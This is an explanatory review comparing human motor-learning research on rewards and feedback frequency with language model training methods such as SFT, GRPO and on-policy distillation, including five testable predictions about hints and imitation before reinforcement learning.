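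Among those who carried on, people who had practised with rewards alone largely kept their adjustment, while those who had seen the cursor did not. The rewards-only group did this despite having hit the target less often during practice. But rewards gave no advantage to people who stopped aiming away from the target, so most of the lasting benefit seems to have come from a strategy that people could stop using when asked.

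In a second experiment, 30 people adapted to a 20° rotation and then practised with only hit-or-miss feedback. Ten had about a second to prepare each reach, and they kept hitting the rewarded area. Another ten had to start moving within 0.3 seconds, too little time to work out where to aim, and they could not keep hitting it. Nor could the last ten, for whom the rotation had been introduced gradually and who were mostly unaware of its size. Izawa and Shadmehr's rewards-only group succeeded even though their rotation was also introduced gradually, but it was only 8° and they had received rewards throughout, so they never had to search far for a hit.

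Todorov and colleagues report that only 20% of the participants in Shmuelof and colleagues' experiment consciously noticed the rotation, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate strategy. Codol and colleagues count any adjustment that people can suppress on request as explicit control, even if they cannot describe it, so the two results may be compatible. In their review *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay and colleagues (2024) also conclude that only a small part of learning from hit-or-miss feedback is implicit. If so, people mainly retain a memory of where to aim, and there is less need to assume that a slow, automatic process strengthens successful movements.

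### Do rewards help people remember other skills?

In *Error-based and reinforcement learning in basketball free throw shooting* (2023), people who trained with reinforcement were still improving seven days later, without further practice, while people who trained with error feedback had fallen back to their starting level. However, *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward* (2018) found that rewards did not lead to better retention than error feedback. Its 12 participants learned to correct the natural mismatch between where they saw a position and where they felt their hand to be, and both kinds of feedback quickly reduced their errors from about 4 cm to nearly zero. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from rewards.

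*Visuomotor Adaptation* also cautions that the studies crediting reinforcement with lasting adaptation had people repeat the same movement. Those people may simply have remembered a reach that worked, which would also explain why learning from rewards spread so little to other targets in Izawa and Shadmehr's experiment. Someone who had to reach somewhere new each time might therefore gain much less from reward practice.

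Researchers have also claimed that rewards and punishments have different effects. In *Reward improves long-term retention of a motor memory*, Abe and colleagues (2011) trained people with rewards, punishments or neither. All three groups improved about equally during training, but six hours later only the rewarded group had kept its gains. Galea and colleagues (2015) reported that punishment improved performance during practice, while reward improved retention.

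*A failure to replicate the dissociable effects of punishment and reward* describes a preregistered online experiment that tested this claim with 202 people. They learned a repeating sequence of 12 key presses. In one group, a red box flashed and people lost points if they pressed the wrong key or were slower than their median time in the previous block. In the other, a green box flashed and people gained points if they were correct and faster than that median. Both groups improved, and their performance did not differ significantly during practice, later that day or the next day.

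The two groups received almost the same information in different framings, because seeing no red box meant much the same as seeing a green one. GRPO would also treat the two schemes alike, since rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −1 after subtracting the average. With about 100 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.2. It also had no group without rewards or punishments, so the improvement may have come from practice alone.

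This failure to replicate is a reason for caution about related research, especially since much of the evidence for reward practice also comes from small groups. It does not refute Shmuelof and colleagues, who compared rewards with corrections in a reaching task. Codol and colleagues' replication is the best evidence that reward practice after correction can help people retain an adjustment, but it also shows that the benefit may be narrow.

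### Modelling practice as policy-gradient RL

Adapting to a rotated cursor takes minutes, and most people already know how to reach. Skills such as throwing take much longer to refine. Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, a preprint reviewed by the journal *eLife*, proposes that people refine them through the same kind of policy-gradient rule that developers use to train language models. For a movement with one adjustable quantity, the rule is:

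```
new aim = old aim + learning rate × (score − recent average score)
                  × (attempt − old aim) / variance of attempts
```

Suppose someone aims straight ahead when the correct reach is 8° to the right, and their attempts vary with a standard deviation of 4°. Their score is minus the distance from the correct reach, so it averages about −8. A reach 5° to the right scores −3, which is better than average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule moves the aim 0.16° to the right, towards that attempt. A reach 3° to the left scores −11, which is worse than average, so the rule moves the aim away from it, 0.06° to the right. The aim improves in both cases, although the score contains no information about direction. But it improves slowly, and only because the attempts vary. Izawa and Shadmehr's rewards-only group also had the most variable reaches.

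A similar rule adjusts how much the attempts vary. If attempts close to the current aim score better than average, variation falls. The model therefore predicts that people first move their average attempt towards something that works and then gradually become more consistent.

Haith compared these predictions with human data from three tasks. In a virtual game of skittles, people chose the angle and speed for releasing a ball on a string. Nine players quickly found a better average throw and then became less variable, much as the model did. In the second task, 13 people learned to control a cursor by moving both hands in an unfamiliar way. Most of their improvement came from reduced variability, which the model also reproduced. In the third, people steered a cursor through a narrow arc and improved steadily over 960 attempts.

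People began the two-handed task far better than the model, which started from random movements and needed about 1,000 attempts to reach people's starting level. When Haith instead started the model from each person's early performance, its progress closely matched that person's. Haith suggests that people reason their way to a sensible first approach and then refine it through reinforcement. This resembles the usual order in language model training, except that people started from understanding the task rather than from imitating thousands of examples.

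Haith compared the model with other theories mostly by argument, and did not fit a rival model to the same data. Haith argues that error-based models explain changes in people's average movement but not the fall in variability, and that they require learners to know already how to turn an error into a better movement. Haith also chose the model's learning rates so that it would improve about as fast as people.

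The *eLife* editors called the study valuable and its evidence convincing, but judged that it fell short of a general theory because it did not make clear when the framework offers insights that others do not. One reviewer found the match with human data unsurprising, since a model that adjusts its average and variability should be able to reproduce people becoming more accurate and consistent. The same reviewer noted that people could see the direction of their errors in all three tasks, so they might have learned from corrections. Another pointed out that Haith had not studied generalisation, one of the few places where experiments have found a difference between the two kinds of learning. A more decisive test would give people a graded score while hiding where they had missed, then check whether they still improved as the model predicts.

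## Which features of human feedback have a counterpart in language model training?

A golf coach who halves the feedback frequency reports on 25 putts out of 50, but the golfer still makes every putt, feels every stroke and aims without help. In language model training, "half the feedback" could mean any of four changes that a developer can make independently. The table shows them for a model practising 17 + 26.

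| What varies | One setting | The other setting | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts graded | A program checks all four rollouts | It checks two and ignores the rest | KR after 100% or 50% of putts |
| Signals within an attempt | A teacher model scores every token | A program scores only the final number | A live tone during a reach, or KR afterwards |
| Whose attempt it is | The model's own working | An expert's working | Practising, or watching a demonstration |
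| Help that will be absent at test | The prompt includes "7 + 6 = 13, carry 1" | The prompt contains only the question | A robot steering the hand, or an unaided attempt |

For people, KR is both a grade and an aid, because a golfer who hears "ten centimetres short" remembers it while aiming the next putt. In standard RL, the score serves only as a grade. It changes the parameters but never appears in the prompt, and the model starts each rollout with no record of how the last one went. Grading more rollouts therefore doesn't teach the model to depend on feedback that will be missing at evaluation. An agent that sees the results of software tests while it works could come to depend on them, because they are part of the text it responds to.

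*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey of how people can teach RL systems, similarly distinguishes guidance before an action from feedback after it. Guidance narrows what the learner tries, but the learner still needs an evaluation of what it did.

### Whose attempts, and how many signals?

SFT and RL differ in two of these ways. SFT gives a signal on every token of an expert's text, while RL usually gives one score for the model's whole attempt. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes three of the four combinations below. The fourth is offline RL, which trains on stored answers and their scores.

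| | One score per attempt | A signal on every token |
|---|---|---|
| **Text from another source (off-policy)** | Offline RL | SFT |
| **The model's own attempts (on-policy)** | RL, such as GRPO | On-policy distillation |

In on-policy distillation, the model writes a rollout and a stronger teacher model scores each token:

```
advantage of a token = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far)
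```

Suppose the model is adding 17 + 26 and writes a token that skips carrying the 1. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the token's advantage is about −3.4. Once the carry is missing, both models may assign similarly high probabilities to 33, so the later tokens have advantages close to zero. GRPO would have given every token in the rollout the same advantage of −0.58.

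Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer was zero because they melt. The learner treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong answer itself, which followed predictably from them. This is quite unlike knowledge of results (KR), because it is like grading each moment of a golfer's swing without saying where the ball went.

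The post compares RL to playing chess without a coach, SFT to watching a grandmaster in positions a novice would rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

Comparing SFT with RL cannot show which of the differences in the table mattered. On-policy distillation helps separate them because it differs from SFT mainly in whose attempts the model learns from, and from RL mainly in the number of signals, although its scores also come from a different source than RL's. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) uses this reasoning to ask why RL alters relatively few of a model's parameters. If the cause is the small number of signals, on-policy distillation should alter many more. If the cause is training on text close to what the model already writes, on-policy distillation should also alter few. On-policy distillation is also in commercial use,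 and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

More feedback signals do not necessarily carry proportionally more information. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Scoring 500 tokens produces far more signals, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that such counts can greatly overstate what a model can use. Two tokens may call for nearly the same parameter change, and some changes reflect quirks of one rollout. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) describes methods that score only selected tokens, such as those where the model is uncertain or its predictions differ from the teacher's. These methods resemble the coaches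 who corrected only the gymnasts' key errors, so if the model does better, the reason may be which tokens were selected.

### The proposed human mechanisms, one at a time

**Dependence on an aid.** The idea that feedback becomes part of the task has a clear counterpart in training with hints. A hint changes the prompt and therefore the probability of every token after it. Training can raise the probability of a correct answer given the question and the hint without raising it as much given the question alone.

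*SPROUT* (2026), which trains models on long software tasks, reports that when the model received a hint derived from a checker's feedback, it often relied on the hint by reciting it, quoting expected values from it or citing it to justify later steps. Developers have to remove the hint from the text they use for the update, which leaves a rollout that responds to a missing message. *SPROUT* avoids this by writing the guidance as a step in the model's own voice.

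Reliance on hints may be easier to detect and correct in a model than in a person, because developers can use methods that no coach can. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures reliance by comparing how likely the model is to write the same correct rollout with and without the hint. If the two probabilities are about equal, the rollout hardly depended on the hint. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) treats rollouts written with a hint as off-policy and reweights them so that the update targets performance without the hint.

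**Neglect of one's own senses** mostly has no counterpart in language model training. As Fujii and colleagues describe the guidance hypothesis, attempts without feedback let learners combine what they remember from earlier feedback with what they sense now. A golfer who is told nothing about a putt has still felt the stroke, whereas an ungraded rollout produces no update in standard RL. The model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes and may correct a mistake, but without a score its parameters don't change. A developer could reward answers on which most rollouts agree, as a substitute for an internal sense of error. But that would be a new source of feedback, and the model would not develop it just because other feedback stopped.

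If the number of rollouts stays the same, grading fewer of them simply removes information. GRPO needs both successes and failures on a question, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the probability of such a mixed group:

```
P(mixed group) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G
```

Here p is the chance that one rollout succeeds and G is the number graded. For a hard question with p = 0.01, the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, is 15% when G = 16 and 8% when G = 8. Grading half as many rollouts therefore removes nearly half of the model's chances to learn from the question, whereas the golfer on a 50% schedule misses half of the reports but still feels every swing.

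**Needless corrections.** An RL update is computed from a random sample of rollouts, so part of it is noise. A model updated after every rollout would shift back and forth with that noise, like a golfer who corrects for every random miss. Developers reduce the noise by averaging over many rollouts before each update. Thinking Machines Lab's distillation run, for example, used about 150 updates for 77,000 questions with four rollouts each, or roughly 2,050 rollouts per update.

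In the earlier example, correcting after every putt widened the golfer's scatter from 30 to 42 cm. If the golfer instead made 2,050 putts and then corrected by the average error, the scatter would be 30.01 cm. Rollouts on the same question are not fully independent, so averaging helps a model less than it helps the golfer, but the benefit is still large. Training in batches resembles summary feedback, although the longest summaries in the classic arm-movement experiment covered only 15 attempts. Standard training therefore already has whatever protection summary feedback offers against overcorrection.

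### Teacher forcing as physical guidance

Under teacher forcing, the model can still predict the next token wrongly, and the loss records the error. But the expert's token replaces the wrong one before the model predicts again. This is like an instructor pulling a golfer's club back into line every centimetre of the swing. The golfer feels each small deviation but never finds out where it would have led. Teacher forcing is closer to a robot that steers the hand than to a mechanical stop, which leaves no error to learn from.

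Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method in which a system copies an expert's actions, and report that errors compound in both. Suppose a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong as long as the text so far looks like an expert's. If it always recovers at once, a 100-token answer will contain 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If it never recovers, so that every token after the first error is also wrong, the average is 4.9. For a 200-token answer, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8. Without recovery, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens. Real models fall somewhere in between, so recovery is worth measuring.

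SFT can show a model how to recover from a mistake, because an expert's answer may include a mistake and its correction. This is like watching another learner, which does help people, but the model has not had to fix a mistake of its own.

*VLA-OPD* (2026) proposes a remedy for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. The learner acts, and a teacher then labels what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, including those where it had gone off track. Thinking Machines Lab traces the same idea to DAgger, a method from 2010. An instructor would do something similar by letting the golfer miss and then demonstrating the next putt from where the ball stopped.

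### Other differences between people and models

People in motor-learning experiments have usually had little or no practice at the task, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before SFT begins. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this is a reason to be wary of analogies with animals, since evolution built in much of what animals can do, while developers train models to imitate text that people have put online. Karpathy also suspects that people use reinforcement mostly for motor-like tasks, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. If he is right, motor learning is the best human comparison for RL as a process but a poor guide to how people learn to reason.

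Xiang, Jin and colleagues (2025) are more comfortable with the analogy. In *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning*, they liken pretraining to the abilities people inherit in their genes. Patel objected to this kind of comparison in the interview, saying that evolution seems to supply a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The disagreement matters for findings that depend on what learners already know, such as the expertise reversal effect. A base model trained on thousands of worked sums is not a novice at addition, even if it responds to "17 + 26" by writing another worksheet problem instead of the answer.

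A model's parameters do not change overnight, as people's memories can. This may not matter much for feedback frequency, since *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found no clear difference between immediate and next-day tests in people. The nearest thing to forgetting in a model comes from further training. Thinking Machines Lab found that training an assistant on a company's internal documents made it worse at following instructions. A retention test for a model should therefore come after training on something else, rather than after a delay.

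Models do not get tired or lose interest, so feedback effects that work through motivation in humans should not carry over to them. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning*, for example, attributes the benefits of less frequent feedback partly to motivation and partly to learners' awareness of their own learning.

The amount of practice also differs greatly. Sadowski and colleagues' gymnasts made 640 attempts, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's run used about 308,000 rollouts and was short by the field's standards. Over that many rollouts, a small benefit or harm per attempt could add up to a large one, or a model could have time to recover from a bad start that would still affect a person's test results. We can't tell from the human experiments which would happen.

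### Who has made the comparison?

Machine-learning researchers have often noted that model training resembles human learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) suggested that an animal may imitate more early in its learning and benefit more from its own experience later. Karpathy has compared training to a textbook, where the exposition is like pretraining, the worked problems are like supervised fine-tuning, and the practice problems, which come with only a final answer, are like reinforcement learning.

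The closest comparison with motor learning concerns robots. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of vision-language-action models and organised them by Newell's theory that movement depends on the environment, the learner's body and the task. Their survey classifies training methods but does not test a feedback schedule.

Other researchers borrow from education. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) and *AutoScaffold* cite the psychologists Vygotsky and Wood for scaffolding, the principle of supporting learners at first and withdrawing the support as they become competent. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) lists further examples, including SEELE, a system that varies the length of its hints to keep about half of the rollouts correct.

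The success of these methods would not show that models learn as people do. The chance of a mixed group is highest when the model succeeds half of the time, so GRPO should benefit from medium difficulty however people learn. The challenge point framework also favours medium difficulty, but on the grounds that people can take in only so much information from one attempt.

A few studies have given people and neural networks the same task. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), small networks learned over the same number of trials as people, with an update after each trial. Both learned a general rule before its exceptions. But the researchers tuned the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match average human accuracy, and they did not vary how often feedback was given.

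*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) comes closer to testing what happens when help is removed. People and models taught a learner, in some conditions with an extra step intended to improve their teaching choices. One version of the step helped people, who still taught better after it was removed. The models carried out the step correctly but showed no consistent benefit, and several taught worse. Support may therefore not work the same way in people and models, though the study tested instructions in a prompt rather than feedback on practice.

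No one appears to have tested the guidance hypothesis by varying how often a language model receives feedback, so the evidence has to come from experiments that developers ran for other reasons.

### Five predictions

The comparison leads to five predictions that such experiments could contradict. The predictions about removed aids, missing errors and misleading scores rest on mechanisms that people and models plausibly share. The prediction about fading has weaker support. The prediction about fewer signals has almost no mechanism behind it, but the guidance hypothesis would imply it if that hypothesis applied to models unchanged.

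1. **Help that is absent at test leaves the model reliant on it.** Take questions that a model can sometimes solve alone. If it always practises them with hints, it should later do worse on the bare questions than a model that had the same number of updates without hints. A drop when the hints disappear is not enough, because hints raise the practice score by design. Zhang and colleagues report that a fixed set of written strategies left a model 8.1 points below ordinary RL on simulated household tasks, though those strategies may simply not have suited it. In *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), giving hints from the very start, without an initial period of unaided attempts, reduced performance by 9.2% in relative terms. Equal scores on the bare questions would count against the prediction.

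2. **Practice without one's own errors leaves weak recovery.** An SFT model and an on-policy model with the same pass@1 should differ when each has to continue from a mistake of the kind it tends to make. The on-policy model should reach the right answer more often. If the SFT model recovers just as well, teacher forcing does not do the harm that the analogy with physical guidance suggests.

3. **Fading beats both constant help and abrupt removal.** *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* reduces help according to `1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))`, where t runs from 0 to 1 over training. With t₀ at 0.5, setting α to 0 gives constant help at half strength, and a very large α gives full help that stops abruptly halfway. Setting α to 10 lowers the help from 92% a quarter of the way through to 8% at three quarters. All three provide the same total amount, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the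 schedule. The prediction fails if either of the other schedules does as well as fading on unaided tests.

4. **Fewer signals by themselves improve learning.** Let a teacher score every token of a model's rollouts in one run and a random half of the tokens in another, with the same questions and the same number of rollouts. The half has to be random, because choosing the most informative tokens would change the content of the feedback as well as the amount. If the run with fewer scores does no better, the prediction is wrong, even if it does almost as well and costs less.

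5. **Scores during guided practice mislead about later learning.** Zhang and colleagues warn that strong help can let a model succeed without learning to solve the task alone. The SFT loss may mislead in a similar way, since it measures predictions that always follow an expert's text. Rank several training methods or checkpoints by their scores during guided practice, then again by their unaided scores or by how much they gain from later RL. The rankings should often disagree. If they nearly always match, developers can trust the practice score, and the distinction between performance and learning matters much less for models than it does for people.

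## Does a model need imitation before reinforcement can work?

A model has to succeed at least occasionally before RL can improve it, but that doesn't always require a separate imitation phase. Pretraining is itself imitation on an enormous scale, and it is enough for some tasks. On other tasks, whether an RL run learns anything can depend on first training the model on a few hundred examples.

### Why a model has to succeed sometimes

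With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as successes become rare.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | Mixed groups with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | about 100% |
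| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* gives the chance of a mixed group as roughly G × p when p is small. Eight times as many rollouts then produce about eight times as many mixed groups, but take eight times the compute. If p is zero, extra rollouts produce no mixed groups.

The formula shows why a little SFT can help a lot. If SFT raises a model's success rate on a question from 1% to 10%, the chance of a mixed group of eight rises from 8% to 57%. The average success rate across questions can be misleading, though, because a model that always solves half of them and never solves the rest averages 50% but never produces a mixed group.

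A model can also learn when most training steps provide no learning signal. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight rollouts per question. In about 70% of the steps, every rollout failed and the loss was zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward in the other steps was a healthy 0.48.

Partial credit can produce a signal even when every answer is wrong. Developers often give a small reward for the right format, so some wrong answers may score higher than others. Verma warns that a model can then learn the format perfectly while its accuracy stays at zero.

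### RL straight after pretraining

The best-known evidence that RL can work without SFT comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models trained from the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone because the team suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning it could discover. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

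R1-Zero's pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward didn't require these behaviors. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also of limited use for tasks such as writing, because it was rewarded only on reasoning tasks.

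For the second model, R1, the team began with SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. They followed this with RL, another round of SFT and more RL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second SFT round used about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. The team also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

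Imitation mainly made R1's output readable and the model useful for more tasks. R1-Zero shows that RL did not need SFT to get started. The two models differ in too many ways to show how much each SFT round contributed to reasoning.

However, R1-Zero could already solve some problems before RL began. If every training question had been as hard for the base model as the average AIME question, about 93% of its first groups of sampled answers would have contained both correct and incorrect ones. The model gained this ability by imitation during pretraining, so "RL without imitation" means RL without a separate SFT phase.

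### How much pretraining is enough?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this by applying RL to a model partway through pretraining. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical text, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran SFT, RL, or SFT followed by RL until performance stopped improving. SFT used one written solution per question, while RL used only the final answer.

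After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of the amount usually recommended for a model of this size, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL and had a higher pass@1 than SFT alone.

A 2% success rate still leaves room for learning. Bansal and colleagues used 32 rollouts per question, so up to 48% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The true share was probably lower, because they measured the 2% with eight solved examples in the prompt and some questions must have been harder than others.

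They also tested whether more rollouts would help a weak model. They took questions that a 1-billion-parameter model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts and trained on them with either 5 or 64 rollouts per question. Both runs reached about the same final accuracy, but the run with 5 rollouts needed much less computation. This fits the approximation above, in which larger groups yield no more mixed groups per rollout when successes are rare.

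The early successes depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, changing only the seed made some runs fail to improve, and the 18% comes from runs that worked. At 4 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues compared a good seed with a bad one. The two runs earned almost identical rewards in training, but on held-out questions the bad run earned only the 10% of the reward given for correct formatting. It may have memorised answers to the training questions, and the training reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

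SFT followed by RL also beat RL alone on MATH, a set of competition problems, at every stage of pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did, and the gap between the two methods remained. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining let RL alone raise its score much further and come closer to SFT followed by RL.

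The added text included solutions to MATH-style problems. The original pretraining data also contained FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, much like an SFT dataset. So the experiment shows that developers can supply the necessary imitation during pretraining, but not that a model can do without it.

After SFT, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32, so the model became more reliable but solved a slightly narrower range of questions. RL straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model how to solve the same questions, leaving few new solutions to find through RL. But SFT had also raised pass@32 considerably, and from 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. The drop during RL is therefore not evidence of a worse final model.

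SFT also did better when the model had more solutions to imitate. With an average of 23 solutions per question instead of one, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues combined the two methods by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at each step. Among methods using one solution per question, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint tested, but a lower pass@1 than either RL or SFT alone. SFT alone also lowered scores on non-mathematical tests by 5 to 8 points, a loss the combined method avoided. They weighted the two updates equally throughout, so a different balance may work better, although *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* found that separate phases outperformed other ways of mixing.

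### Which skills have to be in place?

A success rate does not show what a model has learned. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can combine two skills that a model has learned separately, recalling facts from training and using new facts given in the prompt. They invented thousands of biographies so that no model could have seen the facts before the experiment.

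The combined task required the model to use both information in the prompt and facts it remembered. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner does. Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of difficulty: familiar chains of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation"; new chains of familiar relations; and chains with a relation that had never appeared in a practice question. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the combined task, in per cent.

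| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the two separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| SFT on the combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on the separate skills, then RL on the combined task | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SFT on the separate skills and the combined task together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

SFT on about 181,000 combined questions worked very well on familiar chains but failed on new relations. SFT on the separate skills followed by RL on 12,800 combined questions did far better on new relations. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved little with the same RL.

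A model can receive a learning signal and still benefit little from it. In a further comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained other models on 10% or 20% of the combined questions, which gave them about the same starting score as the model with the two separate skills. That model roughly doubled its score during RL, while the others hardly improved. GRPO needs mixed groups, but the content of the successful rollouts also matters. A model that succeeds by repeating memorised chains may only get better at repeating them.

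The model given SFT on separate skills also stayed ahead of its pre-RL version when both had 512 attempts per question. When SFT covered the combined task instead, the pre-RL version caught up within 32 attempts. This supports Bansal and colleagues' explanation for narrowing, because here too RL added little range when SFT had already covered the same task.

Cheng and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their claim that the separate skills are a strict prerequisite. SFT on everything together reached 43.3% on new relations without any RL, so much of the benefit may come from including the separate skills. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the skills first was better for new relations (36.9% against 17.1%) but worse for familiar chains (74.9% against 83.8%). Which preparation is better depends on how much the final questions differ from the training questions.

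They also started RL from four checkpoints of the model learning the separate skills. After 1,000 steps of SFT, when the loss was 0.44, RL worked poorly. After 2,000 steps, when the loss was 0.16, it worked much better, even though the model's score before RL had improved only moderately. Results peaked at around 3,000 steps, with a loss of 0.05. Another 1,000 steps reduced the loss to 0.0004, close to memorising the data, but neither helped nor harmed RL, so too little imitation was the greater risk in this experiment.

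### Knowing the parts without ever finding the whole

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model with both skills could already answer some combined questions before RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studied what happens when a model has learned every part of a task but never produces a complete solution.

The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 47291 gives 72914 and then 02914. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then identical RL. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, in per cent. The figures after RL are averages over three runs.

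| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

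After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from RL. Training on just 100 combined examples led to some complete solutions, and RL then made these solutions much more common.

Qu found that Gemma, which seems to be an exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. The test included only 9,600 attempts, 64 on each of 150 problems, so it could easily have missed successes that rare. Developers therefore can't conclude from a zero on a test that RL will fail, and should check whether the model ever solves the questions they plan to train on.

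Another result suggests that a model may not need to master each part before RL can help. Models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples could hardly ever perform G on its own, but they sometimes used it correctly within a full solution, and RL improved them. Models given only 100 combined examples never succeeded and learned nothing from RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether testing the skills separately predicts the outcome of RL any better than counting complete solutions. The models were also tiny, and the parts of their artificial task are much easier to define than those of real mathematics or programming.

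### A short imitation phase in practice

Models that use tools often need examples because a single badly formatted command can make an attempt fail. Verma's search agent started RL before it could write well-formed search queries, so every rollout failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. After SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some rollouts passed and others failed, so the agent could start learning from the same reward.

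However, a reward stuck at zero does not always mean the model needs SFT. Verma's first run got zero reward in 156 steps, and starting with an easier task fixed this. In another run, a 256-token limit cut off every answer before the end. Raising the limit solved the problem.

When SFT helps, it can do so in different ways. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), on turning practical planning problems into mathematical ones, used just 1,410 SFT examples before RL. Of these, 405 came from a group that the base model had always got wrong and that would otherwise have given GRPO nothing to learn from. In *VepAgent* (2026), a model predicting events in videos used its tools less and less during RL, so the researchers put SFT first. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that SFT did not improve a search agent's final accuracy but prevented occasional collapses in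 which the agent wrote garbled commands.

Other experiments found better final results when SFT came before RL. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents to build machine-learning systems, using an RL method that draws on verified solutions to score attempts. After 100 RL updates, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 52.4% of tasks with SFT first and 43.6% without it. The model with SFT received more training overall, though, so this does not show how best to divide a fixed budget. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a fixed set of mathematics questions between the two phases and got the best result with 30% for SFT.

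In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions raised an agent's reward during later RL, but the agent did no better on validation tasks than one that had skipped SFT. The proposed explanation is that the agent had copied patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened. When RL started instead from a model trained on written critiques, it took about 60 steps to match the best validation score that the agent without SFT reached in 300 steps.

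### Is a base model like a novice?

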